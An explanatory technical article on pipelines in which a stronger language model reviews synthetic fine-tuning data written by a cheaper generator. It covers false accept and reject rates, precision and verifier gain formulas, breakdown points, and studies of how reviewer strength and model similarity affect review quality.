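# Reviewing Model-Generated Training Data with a Stronger Model

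## How does this kind of pipeline work, and why is it used?

Much of the text that developers now use to train language models comes from other language models. Usually, a small, cheap model (the *generator*) writes examples in bulk, a more capable model (the *reviewer*) checks them, and a third model (the *student*) trains on those that pass. Each example is a *candidate* until it passes review. Many papers call the reviewer a verifier or an LLM (large language model) judge. Training data made this way is called "synthetic". *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) defines the word by origin, as material produced by an automated pipeline rather than by human annotators.

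The examples usually serve supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, set out the mechanics. An example consists of an instruction, sometimes some input for the instruction to work on, and a response. Software joins the parts and cuts the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Training then adjusts the student so that it gives more probability to each token of the response, given everything before it. For one example, training tries to make this quantity small:

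L = − Σ log P(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

The sum includes only the response tokens, and the instruction serves as context. The formula doesn't account for whether a response is correct, so training teaches the student to imitate wrong responses in the same way as right ones. It therefore matters a great deal which responses are included in the training set.

People can write the responses, as they did for a long time, but *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) reports that their work is in short supply because of privacy constraints, the need for experts, and the price. Using a model to generate the responses removes most of the price, and for some jobs the model can be very small. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models of different sizes rephrase web pages, then trained new models on the results. Those trained on text from the 1-billion-parameter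 version of Google's Gemma 3 averaged 15.31 on a set of benchmarks, against 14.76 for those trained on text from the 27-billion version. On one more demanding rewriting prompt, however, a 4-billion model beat the 1-billion one. The dataset they built from these findings cost up to 30 times less to generate than earlier ones. The result applies only loosely to fine-tuning data, because writing a correct answer from scratch is harder than rewording a web page that already contains the facts.

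A cheap generator can be expected to make more mistakes on such work, and it makes them in patterns. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces failures of synthetic data to blind spots in the generating model, which a different model may not share. There is also an argument from cost. The expense of running a model grows with the number of tokens it writes. A response may run to thousands of tokens and a verdict to a few dozen, so a developer who cannot afford to have the strong model write everything may still afford to have it read everything. (The saving shrinks if the reviewer reasons at length before each verdict.)

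In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) built a pipeline of this kind. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to turn web documents into question-and-answer pairs, and used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to judge the pairs until they had about 100,000 good ones. They then trained the final generator on those pairs. For the full dataset of more than a billion pairs, they switched to a 3.8-billion-parameter judge, only slightly larger than the generator.

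### One example from start to finish

In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) turned legal provisions, such as section 857 of the German Civil Code, under which possession passes to the heir, into training questions for models that answer questions on German law. Their prompt gives the generator the text of a section and asks for up to five questions that a client might ask a lawyer. The questions must not name the statute, but the answers must cite it, rely only on the given text and follow a fixed data format. In one example, a sole heir asks whether he must wait for court proceedings before he has access to his late brother's belongings. The answer is no, because possession has already passed to him under section 857.

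In a typical pipeline, ordinary software checks each candidate first. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library whose first gate confirms that every required field is present and that the length is within bounds. The library saves output it cannot parse to a file of rejects, along with the reason. Large developers run similar checks at scale. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model trained on more than 18 million examples. Its developers removed tool-using examples that lacked a definition of the tool, as well as reasoning that repeated itself in loops. They also searched for phrases such as "our nation", because some generators had produced answers containing nationalistic language.

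A program can sometimes check whether the candidate is correct. For example, one target in *AutoSFT* (2026) is an instruction to repeat the request word for word without using a comma, which a few lines of code can verify. If the candidate is itself code, the pipeline can run it, which is called an *execution check*. *CRAFT* (2026) starts with two such checks. The first removes code that crashes or times out, and the second removes code whose output is empty or incomplete. A panel of LLM judges then compares the remaining code with the request. Filtering reduced more than 100,000 generations to 15,100. The execution checks run first so that large models don't review broken code. *Know When To Fold 'Em* checks a solution while the generator is still writing it, so that a bad one stops early.

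Software could confirm that the answer about the brother's belongings cites section 857, but it cannot judge whether the section supports the answer, so the reviewer does that. Bashir's team gave the reviewer the clause, the question-answer pairs, and written criteria. The reviewer answers "yes" if the question is specific and answerable from the clause and the answer is accurate, complete and fully supported. It answers "no" if the pair is vague, repeats another pair, or contains a hallucination, which the prompt defines as information not explicitly stated in the clause. It gives a one-sentence reason for each verdict.

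Written criteria reduce the reviewer's discretion but do not eliminate it. If the answer also said that the heir needs a certificate from the probate court, the reviewer should reject it, even if the claim is true, because the clause does not mention this requirement. The printed answer is harder to judge. The clause does not mention courts at all, so a very literal reviewer could reject the pair, while a sensible one would accept the point because it follows from the rule.

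The pipeline then checks accepted pairs for duplicates. CuratorKIT can remove exact copies by comparing fingerprints of the text and near copies by comparing short runs of characters. It catches paraphrases by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. By default, it drops a candidate whose similarity to an accepted one exceeds 0.92. *AutoSFT* also compares the pairs with the benchmark questions, so that the student model does not train on questions it will be tested on. The pipeline then converts the remaining pairs to the training format and merges them with the rest of the data.

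A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A *false accept* is a faulty candidate that the reviewer accepts, and the false accept rate is the share of faulty candidates it accepts. A *false reject* is a good candidate that the reviewer rejects, and the false reject rate is the share of good candidates it rejects. The *generator error rate* is the share of candidates that are faulty before review. Developers commonly publish the *yield*, the share of all candidates that the reviewer accepts. But they need to know the *precision* of the accepted set, the share of accepted examples that are good, and they can't calculate it from the yield alone.

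### Verdicts, scores, rankings and repairs

The German reviewer gives a yes-or-no verdict, and other pipelines do the same with more conditions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) studies agents that hand parts of a job to other agents. Its judge checks whether each recorded run has a correct result, whether the agents kept within their permissions, whether they actually used the skill in question, and whether the run looks natural. The judge rejects any run that fails a check. Of 4,413 runs, 2,871 passed, and the most common fault was a wrong or incomplete result. *Probe to Act* (2026) studies agents that use a web browser. Its judge, Google's Gemini-3-Pro, first writes a marking scheme from the task alone, then scores each screenshot for relevance, and finally uses the relevant screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. Its verdicts matched those of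 functional tests 83.0% of the time.

If the reviewer gives scores, the developer can adjust how strict the filter is by changing the cut-off. CuratorKIT's reviewer rates how well the source supports each answer from 0 to 1, with a default cut-off of 0.7. Somebody still has to choose the cut-off, even though a score looks more exact than a yes or no, and a small change in it can affect whether a large part of the dataset is kept.

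In ranking, the reviewer scores or orders several candidate responses to the same prompt. The pipeline keeps the best one, or keeps the best and worst as a pair. Developers use these pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other one. The best candidate may still be poor, so developers often also require a minimum score.

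In the repair form, the reviewer fixes a faulty candidate or instructs the generator to fix it. CuratorKIT first looks for the cause of a rejection. If the generator seems to have ignored its source, the library requests a new answer under a stricter prompt and sends it through the same gate, with at most five model calls per candidate. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which covers training tasks for coding agents, combines repair with rejection. Its judge rejected 30.0% of the tasks that had passed a test-based check and rewrote the problem descriptions of another 16.4%. A prompt in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) goes furthest, telling the reviewer to treat the candidate as a draft and write the final answer itself, even when the draft is correct. The reviewer then acts as a second generator, so its text needs review as much as the first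 draft did.

The developer also decides what the reviewer sees. A reviewer given only the candidate must rely on its own knowledge. If it also receives a source text, such as the German statute, it can check whether the text supports the candidate. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* that access to the exact source passage improved this check for stronger judges. When a reference answer exists, such as the known result of a mathematics problem, the reviewer only has to compare the candidate with it. Test results add evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. In *Arctic-SWE*, for example, the judge could write trial patches and see how the training scorer graded them. Developers may also withhold information. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, the generator worked from a step-by-step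 procedure, but the judge had to assess the run without seeing it.

All of these designs assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. *ReSyn* (2026) calls this difference the generator-verifier gap and explains that a model writing a solution has to solve the problem, while a model writing a checker only has to state the rules a solution must meet. For example, checking a filled sudoku grid is much quicker than solving the puzzle. In ReSyn's experiments, students learned faster from model-written checkers than from model-written answers. But a checker that applies stated rules is a favourable case for the assumption. If a candidate answer gives the year of an obscure treaty and the reviewer has no source to consult, checking the year takes the same knowledge as supplying it. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) calls the limit that a checker's ability places on data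 quality a "verification ceiling". Whether judging is easier is therefore an empirical question, and later experiments have tested it.

### From AlpaGasus to present practice

The best-known early case is *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), which filtered the training data for Stanford's Alpaca model. That data consisted of 52,002 examples with responses from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. *AlpaGasus* used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every response from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples (about 18%) that scored at least 4.5. The number kept depended heavily on the cut-off, since a cut-off of 4.0 would have kept about 39,000.

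ChatGPT appears to have been the stronger model, since the 13-billion-parameter student reached about 90% of text-davinci-003's score on the same test questions but only 78% of ChatGPT's. With GPT-4 as the judge, the student trained on the small set beat the one trained on everything on all four test sets. Human raters preferred the small-set student on 63 of 160 prompts and the other on 33, with 64 ties. The small-set student did worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, scoring 46.12 against 47.89. These models are now long out of date, but the practice of scoring every example and keeping the highest-scoring ones was widely adopted.

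The threshold for keeping an example has become strict, as in LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese models from October 2026. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, collected prompts from about twenty sources and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, write the reasoning and answer for most of them. Software removed output in the wrong format, and an LLM judge then removed questions about the model's identity, which the team handled separately. Next, the judge rated accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality from 1 to 5, and the team kept only examples that scored 5 on all five. If the second turn of a conversation fell short, they kept just the first turn.

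The reviewer here was gpt-oss-120b, the same model as the generator rather than a stronger one. The team used only models whose licences put no conditions on the trained model, which ruled out OpenAI's proprietary models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. CuratorKIT's documentation warns against using the same model for both roles because models are lenient towards their own output, so its example pairs a gpt-4o-mini generator with a gpt-4o judge. In the LLM-jp-4 data, 95,585 of 105,120 prompts from one collection yielded an accepted example when the generator reasoned at high effort, so the reviewer gave full marks on everything at least nine times in ten for that collection. The counts do not show whether this is because gpt-oss-120b writes these answers very well or because it marks its own work leniently.

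A later stage of the same project was closer to the standard design. The team sampled four responses per prompt from its own fine-tuned 8- and 32-billion-parameter models and had the much larger gpt-oss-120b score them. For ordinary prompts, the team kept the best and worst responses as a training pair only if the best scored above 6 out of 10 and at least 2 points higher than the worst.

In the German law project, from January 2026, a GPT-4-based reviewer kept 23,905 of 31,777 candidates (75%). Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a simpler comparison set but do not name the model that generated the reviewed candidates, so it is unclear whether the reviewer was the stronger model. Student models trained on the reviewed set answered legal questions much better than before, but the gain cannot be credited to the reviewer alone because the comparison set was not only unreviewed but also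 used different prompts.

The candidates came in four levels of difficulty. The reviewer accepted 83% of the plain questions about a clause, 74% of the client-style questions and 63% of the short scenarios. It accepted all 441 questions at the fourth level, where each question needs two or more sections of law. Bashir and colleagues take this as a sign that review removes noise and keeps the rare, difficult examples. But their published review prompt provides for only one clause, and the reviewer rejected more than a third of the scenarios, so it may have accepted every fourth-level question because it was unable to assess questions that combine several clauses.

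## How do the reviewer's mistakes limit the quality of the accepted data?

The precision of the accepted set depends on three numbers:

- p, the generator error rate
- φ (phi), the share of good candidates that the reviewer accepts, so that the false reject rate is 1 − φ
- ψ (psi), the false accept rate

A randomly chosen candidate is good with probability 1 − p, and a good candidate passes with probability φ. Accepted good candidates therefore make up (1 − p)φ of everything the generator wrote. By the same reasoning, accepted faulty candidates make up pψ. The two together are the yield, and precision is the good part divided by the whole:

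precision = (1 − p)φ / ((1 − p)φ + pψ)

This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence. Here the evidence is that the reviewer accepted the candidate.

### A worked example

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidates, of which 300 are faulty. The reviewer accepts 90% of the 700 good ones (630) and 20% of the faulty ones (60). The accepted set then has 690 examples, and 8.7% of them are faulty. The table compares this case with three variations.

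| p | φ | ψ | Good accepted | Faulty accepted | Total accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 630 | 60 | 690 | 8.7% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 360 | 120 | 480 | 25.0% |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 630 | 15 | 645 | 2.3% |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 700 | 60 | 760 | 7.9% |

In the second row, the developer switches to a cheaper generator that gets 60% of its candidates wrong. The reviewer is the same, but it now accepts twice as many faulty candidates and fewer good ones, so a quarter of the accepted set is wrong. A precision figure measured with one generator therefore doesn't apply to another.

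The last two rows improve the reviewer instead. Cutting the false accept rate from 20% to 5% reduces the share of wrong examples to 2.3%. Eliminating false rejects altogether adds 70 good examples but only brings the share down to 7.9%. The reason is easier to see if the formula is rewritten as a ratio of wrong to right examples in the accepted set:

wrong : right = p/(1 − p) × ψ/φ

The reviewer affects purity only through the ratio ψ/φ, which is 0.22 in the first row. Since φ is already 0.90, raising it to 1 would lower the ratio by only a tenth, while lowering ψ could reduce it much further. (Raising φ would help much more if the reviewer accepted only 40% of good candidates.) A stricter cut-off usually lowers both rates, and the data get purer only if ψ falls by a larger proportion than φ. If both halve, the developer gets half as much data with the same share of errors.

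A reviewer that accepted 69% of candidates at random would have the same yield as the reviewer in the first row, but 30% of its 690 accepted examples would be wrong.

Measured error rates differ enough between reviewers to substantially change the quality of the accepted data. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect checkers in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for answers that pass a check. On a set of mathematics problems, one LLM reviewer in the survey accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A scoring model called AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. If the generator is wrong 30% of the time, wrong answers would make up 14.7% of the set accepted by the LLM reviewer and 1.4% of the set accepted by AceMath-7B-RM, though AceMath-7B-RM would discard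 far more right answers. This comparison is only illustrative, since the rates come from different tests and the wrong answers shown to AceMath-7B-RM were artificial corruptions.

*VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full counts for a working pipeline that makes pictures with questions and answers to train models that interpret images. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes the question, the answer and a description of the picture. An image model draws the picture, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro checks whether the picture matches the answer. The team inspected all 140 candidates from one run by hand, including the rejected ones, and found 109 good and 31 faulty. Gemini had accepted 99 of the good candidates and one of the faulty ones. That gives p = 0.22, φ = 0.91, ψ = 0.03 and a precision of 99%.

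The false accept rate here is estimated from a single error among 31 faulty candidates. That count is compatible with a true rate as high as about 17% (at the 95% confidence level), and at 17% about 5% of the accepted set would be wrong. Inspecting the rejected candidates was still useful. The accepted ones alone would have given an estimate of precision but not of φ or ψ, which the developer needs to predict how a different generator would affect the data.

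### Verifier gain

High precision may owe little to the reviewer, because a good generator produces it without any review. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore subtract the generator's accuracy, which is 1 − p, and call the result *verifier gain*:

verifier gain = precision − (1 − p)

Review raises accuracy from 70% to 91.3% in the first row of the table, a gain of 21.3 percentage points, and from 40% to 75% in the second row, a gain of 35 points. The gain is larger with the worse generator, even though the accepted data are less accurate. So gain is a good way to compare reviewers on the output of one generator, but a developer choosing a generator should look at precision.

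Substituting the formula for precision gives another form:

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(φ − ψ) / yield

The gain is positive only if the reviewer accepts good candidates more often than faulty ones. A reviewer's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, can therefore be high even when its gain is zero. For example, if the generator is right 95% of the time, a reviewer that accepts everything has 95% accuracy and zero gain.

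Lu and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts real improvement. They paired 12 models as generators with the same 12 as reviewers, in all 144 combinations. For each problem, the generator kept producing answers until the reviewer accepted one, up to ten attempts. The predicted gain tracked the actual improvement more closely with ten attempts than with three, as expected, since the formula describes the limit of unlimited attempts.

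### A better generator can make the reviewer worse

The worked example changes p while φ and ψ stay fixed, but in practice the reviewer's error rates depend on whose work it is checking. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models as both generators and reviewers. When Qwen2.5-72B reviewed mathematics solutions, its false accept rate was 0.32 for those written by the small Llama-3.1-8B and 0.83 for those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models' solutions more often contained easily spotted errors, such as self-contradictions, while stronger models tended to carry an early mistake through a consistent argument.

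Suppose φ is 0.90 throughout, the weak generator is wrong 60% of the time and the strong one is wrong 30% of the time (these three figures are invented). With the weak generator's false accept rate, ψ = 0.32, the formula gives an accepted set that is 35% wrong. Switching to the strong generator would reduce this to 13% if ψ stayed at 0.32. With ψ at 0.83, the accepted set is 28% wrong, so the strong generator still gives purer data, but most of the expected improvement is lost.

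The same effect helps smaller generators. When GPT-4o reviewed solutions to moderately easy mathematics problems, the accuracy gap between Google's 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5. Review helped most with weak-to-medium generators, which made many errors that the reviewer could catch. The acceptance rate of good candidates also changes, because reviewers recognised fewer of the correct answers to hard problems. A developer who replaces the generator should therefore measure φ and ψ again.

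### The breakdown point

The precision formula gives the share of wrong labels in the accepted set, but not how many wrong labels a student can tolerate. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) proved that a threshold exists in a simple case. Each example is a point in a space with many dimensions and belongs to one of two equally common classes. A generator labels the points with error rate p, and a reviewer keeps right labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. The student is a logistic regression, a basic statistical model that separates the classes with a flat boundary, and it trains only on the labels the reviewer kept.

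The threshold, which they call the breakdown point, is

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

As the number of examples grows without limit, the student's accuracy, measured as agreement with the best possible classifier, reaches 100% if p is below p*. If p is above p*, accuracy falls to 0% because the student swaps the two classes.

The breakdown point is the generator error rate at which half of the accepted labels are wrong. This happens when pψ = (1 − p)φ, and solving for p gives φ/(φ + ψ), which equals p*. For the reviewer in the worked example, p* is 0.90/1.10, or about 0.818. If 818 of 1,000 candidates are faulty, the reviewer accepts about 164 of them and about 164 of the 182 good ones. The proof relies on the same comparison, because in the symmetric version of the problem the student classifies every training point correctly if and only if fewer accepted labels are wrong than right.

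Without review, φ and ψ are both 1 and the breakdown point is 0.5. With a perfect reviewer, ψ is 0 and the breakdown point is 1, so any generator that is sometimes right is good enough. Even a mediocre reviewer raises the breakdown point substantially. The LLM reviewer from Gupta and Joshi's survey, which accepted a third of all wrong answers, would have a breakdown point of 0.71.

The result that a student is perfect even when 49% of its labels are wrong depends on strong assumptions. There are only two possible labels. The reviewer judges each example independently, with the same φ and ψ, so the wrong labels are spread evenly among the right ones. The data are unlimited, so even a slim majority of right labels is enough. The points also have a very regular geometry, in which any two members of a class are about equally similar.

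Language model training data doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. An open question has many possible wrong answers, and if these vary, the right answer could be the most common one even when most answers are wrong. A misconception that the generator repeats would have the opposite effect. The theorem is best used to understand how the three numbers interact, and p* shouldn't be used as a safety limit for a real dataset.

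With limited data, the switch from success to failure is no longer abrupt, and more data can hurt. Feng and colleagues simulated the same task with finite datasets. With the weakest of their reviewers, a student trained on about 10,000 accepted examples did better than students trained on more. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) derives error rates for finite datasets in linear regression, where the student predicts a number instead of a class. In this setting, the filter affects the errors in the accepted responses, the number of examples left and the spread of the accepted inputs. A very strict reviewer can therefore leave an error-free set that is too small or too uneven for the student to learn much from. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) also studies linear regression, but over repeated rounds of training, which a later section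 covers.

### The eigenvalue experiment

Feng and colleagues then tested the idea on a task for which a computer can calculate the right answer. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the five eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 symmetric matrix, which describe how the matrix stretches space. The matrix entries were random numbers between −10 and 10. A prediction counted as correct if its total error was less than 1% of the total size of the true eigenvalues. The generator learned from 200,000 correct examples, too few to make it reliable.

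With greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at each step, the generator was right 20.2% of the time. Beam search instead extends several partly written answers, or beams, at once. With 50 beams, at least one answer was right for 60.4% of the matrices, but the answer to which the generator assigned the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time. The generator therefore often produced a right answer without ranking it first, and a reviewer can help by picking out those answers.

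Next, the team built artificial reviewers with known error rates. Each accepted every greedy prediction within the 1% tolerance (φ = 1) and accepted predictions outside it with a fixed probability ψ. Lowering ψ from 1 to 0 raised p* from 0.5 (no review) to 1 (perfect review). The team trained transformers from scratch on 1 million to 10 million accepted examples and averaged the results over five runs.

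Without review, the students were worse than the generator, even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator had learned from. With a perfect reviewer, accuracy nearly doubled. Between these extremes, accuracy rose with p*, and students trained on 10 million examples overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65.

Feng and colleagues describe this turning point as close to the generator's error rate, where the theory puts the transition. The agreement looks rough, because a greedy accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 0.80. A p* of 0.65 corresponds to a ψ of about 0.54, and about two thirds of the accepted labels would then be outside the tolerance. A student could match its generator on such data partly because many of the wrong labels were near misses. The generator's greedy accuracy was 66.9% at a tolerance of 2%, so more than half of the predictions that failed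 the 1% test were off by less than 2%. The student also faced an easier test than the theorem's, since it only had to beat the generator, not reach perfect accuracy.

The same data can improve a weak student and harm one that is already better than the data. Another comparison used 1 million examples per student at the 2% tolerance. Students trained from scratch on unreviewed greedy predictions reached 60.5%, below the generator's accuracy. Those trained on filtered predictions reached 72.1%, and those trained on the 50-beam data reached 84.0%. But a model that already scored 93% fell to 87.3% after training on the 50-beam data.

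The team also ran an experiment on news summaries, which the next section discusses because the stronger model was not the better reviewer.

### Label purity and student ability

For a given generator, the reviewer's error rates determine the precision of the accepted set. A student trained on that set can be more or less accurate than its labels, so the error rates don't limit the student in the same way.

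In the eigenvalue experiment, the reviewer was perfect and every accepted label was within the tolerance, but the student's accuracy rose only from around 20% to below about 40%. One likely reason is that the filter kept only matrices the generator had already solved, so the student saw few of the harder ones.

A student can do better than its labels because random errors partly cancel out. If 80 of 100 answers to similar questions use the right method and the other 20 contain unrelated mistakes, the 80 push the student in the same direction while the 20 push it in many. In reinforcement learning studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the reward was reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when the reward was reversed on 30% of questions.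 These errors were random, and errors that follow a pattern can do far more harm, as a later section explains.

Reinforcement learning also has a different breakdown point, so its results don't transfer directly to fine-tuning on accepted examples. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) analyses a variant in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The paper shows that the direction of learning depends only on φ − ψ, the rate at which the reviewer accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If this difference is positive, the model improves whatever its initial error rate, provided it is right at least occasionally. In the paper's theory, random errors by the reviewer slow learning but don't change where it ends. In tests on Python programming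 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, learning changed direction when φ − ψ crossed zero, as predicted.

Suppose the reviewer from the worked example checks 1,000 candidates, of which 900 are faulty. It accepts 180 faulty ones and 90 good ones, so a student fine-tuned on this set learns from twice as many wrong examples as right ones. Here p is 0.9, which is past the breakdown point of 0.818. In reinforcement learning, the same reviewer still gives a useful signal, because φ − ψ is 0.70. The results differ because reinforcement learning also uses the rejected answers, by making them less likely, whereas a filter discards them.

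Averaging also fails when the errors are concentrated in one category. Suppose that 40 of the 690 accepted examples in the worked example ask for the year of an obscure treaty. The reviewer has no source to consult and accepts almost any plausible date, so 38 of the 40 are wrong. The other 650 examples contain the remaining 22 errors (3.4%). The overall error rate is still 8.7%, and a developer who checks a random sample of 50 would probably see two or three treaties at most. But the student has almost nothing correct to learn from about treaty dates, and right answers about other subjects can't make up for that. In terms of the theorem, each category has its own p, φ and ψ, and one category can be past its breakdown point while the dataset as a whole is far below it.

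Difficulty creates categories of this kind in real data. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, studied a method in which a model attempts a mathematics problem repeatedly until an automatic checker passes one of its solutions. They grouped the problems by the number of attempts needed and asked human experts to recheck a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts found that 28% of the solutions accepted after two attempts were wrong, compared with 35% after three or four and 49% after five to eight. LLM judges missed many of these errors. In the hardest group, which needed five to eight attempts, one judge marked 24.4% of the solutions wrong and another marked 12.6%.

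Rao and colleagues explain the trend with the precision formula, setting φ to 1. On a hard problem the generator is rarely right, so p is high and a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong. Pipelines that ask for a new answer after each rejection therefore fill the gaps in their datasets with the examples most likely to be wrong.

Removing duplicates can have a similar effect. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI systems that search for new knowledge, applies the same arithmetic to valid results that are also new. If the false accept rate stays fixed while new valid results become scarce, invalid results eventually make up most of what the system adds. In the worked example, suppose 600 of the 630 good accepted candidates repeat material already in the dataset, while the 60 faulty ones all differ from one another. Removing the duplicates leaves 90 examples, two thirds of which are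 wrong.

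## Does a stronger model make a better reviewer?

On average, a model that is better at answering questions is also better at judging answers, so developers who want a lower false accept rate usually pick a more capable reviewer. The size of the improvement depends on which model wrote the answers and on whether the reviewer could have answered the questions itself.

### Reviewing related models

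Lu and colleagues tested the assumption broadly, using 37 open-weight models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. These included Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and Qwen models that DeepSeek had retrained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Sixteen were base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The main comparison used the other 21, which had gone through full training. The nine benchmarks covered sudoku, logic formulas, matrix multiplication, mathematics, and general and specialist knowledge. Each reviewer saw a problem and a proposed answer but no reference answer, reasoned in writing, and then called the proposed answer correct or incorrect.

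Models that were better at solving the problems also gave more accurate verdicts. But they accepted a larger share of wrong answers than weaker solvers did when reviewing their own answers or those of other models in their family, and a slightly smaller share when reviewing answers from other families. Verifier gain (the accuracy that review adds) was largest across families and smallest for self-review, where better solvers gained no more than worse ones. A strong model can judge its own answers accurately and still gain little from review, because most of those answers are already right.

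To test whether resemblance was the cause, Lu and colleagues embedded every solution from 12 of the models and measured how similar each pair of models was. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers from models that were more similar to them, and across families the gain fell clearly as similarity rose. The trends were in the same direction when similarity was measured by how much probability the reviewer assigned to the generator's text.

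Reasoning training widened the difference. Qwen3 models with this training solved far more problems than their base versions and added more accuracy when they reviewed other families' answers. But when they reviewed their own answers, their false accept rate was higher and their accuracy gain was smaller. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A review by the same model would then mostly repeat checks it had already made.

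Some of this pattern may come from the generator's strength rather than family resemblance. When a strong model reviews itself, it is reviewing a strong generator, while the models it reviews from other families include much weaker ones. Reviewers miss a larger share of a strong generator's errors than of a weak one's, as the previous section described. Zhou and colleagues compared the generators on the same problems, so harder questions don't explain that difference. The similarity test is better evidence that resemblance matters, although strong models may also resemble one another.

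Neither experiment isolates the common case of a large model reviewing the output of a small one from its own family. In *FineInstructions*, for example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judged the output of a 3-billion-parameter one. Lu and colleagues' within-family averages also include small models reviewing large ones, so the penalty for a pair like this could be smaller than the averages suggest. A reviewer from another family is still the safer choice if it costs about the same.

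### Judging what the reviewer couldn't solve

When Zhou and colleagues read the reviewers' written reasoning, they found that a reviewer tends to work out its own answer and compare it with the candidate's. Suppose it did only that. If it solves a certain kind of question with probability s, it accepts a right answer whenever its own answer is right, so φ = s. It accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. If m is the probability that a reviewer who is wrong has the same wrong answer as the candidate, then

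ψ = (1 − s)m

A reviewer that solves 60% of the questions, with m = 0.1, accepts 60% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones. If the generator is right half the time, about 6% of the accepted set is wrong. For two closely related models, m might be 0.5. The reviewer then accepts 20% of wrong answers, and a quarter of the accepted set is wrong, even though the reviewer still solves 60% of the questions. Under these simplified assumptions, a weak reviewer mainly rejects good data, and faulty data is accepted when the two models make the same mistake.

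The measurements fit the part about good data fairly well. According to Gupta and Joshi, the reviewer in Zhou and colleagues' experiments wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The share of wrong answers it caught showed no clear trend with difficulty. An automated check found a mistake in the reviewer's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejects on hard problems.

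Qwen2.5-72B does worse on wrong answers, with a false accept rate of 0.83 on Qwen3-32B's solutions. That rate is far too high to come from two models independently making the same mistake. More likely, a reviewer that reads a fluent and consistent argument often comes to accept it, so it never has an independent answer to compare.

When a question has few possible answers, comparing each answer with the reviewer's own can work worse than guessing. If the reviewer always gets a three-option question wrong, it rejects every right answer, and it accepts half of the wrong ones if they are split evenly between the two wrong options. Filtering would then make the data worse. Zhou and colleagues say this is why their reviewers scored below chance on some hard reasoning questions.

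How much a more capable reviewer helps therefore depends on the difficulty of the problem. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by how often their 15 models solved a problem, and scored reviewers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers caught. On problems that the models solved 40–50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the reviewer's own solving ability. On hard mathematics it levelled off at around 65%, where chance is 50%. In one hard group, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they were almost equally good reviewers. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points. Spotting a subtle error in someone else's solution seems to require more than the ability to solve the problem.

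*ReSyn*'s generator-verifier gap, the idea that checking is easier than solving, doesn't always hold. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, which included multiple-choice questions, program writing and multi-step problems. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from review for sudoku, logic formulas and mathematics than for factual and specialist knowledge. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 Nano's verdicts on factual questions were no better than random, unlike those of larger models in the same family.

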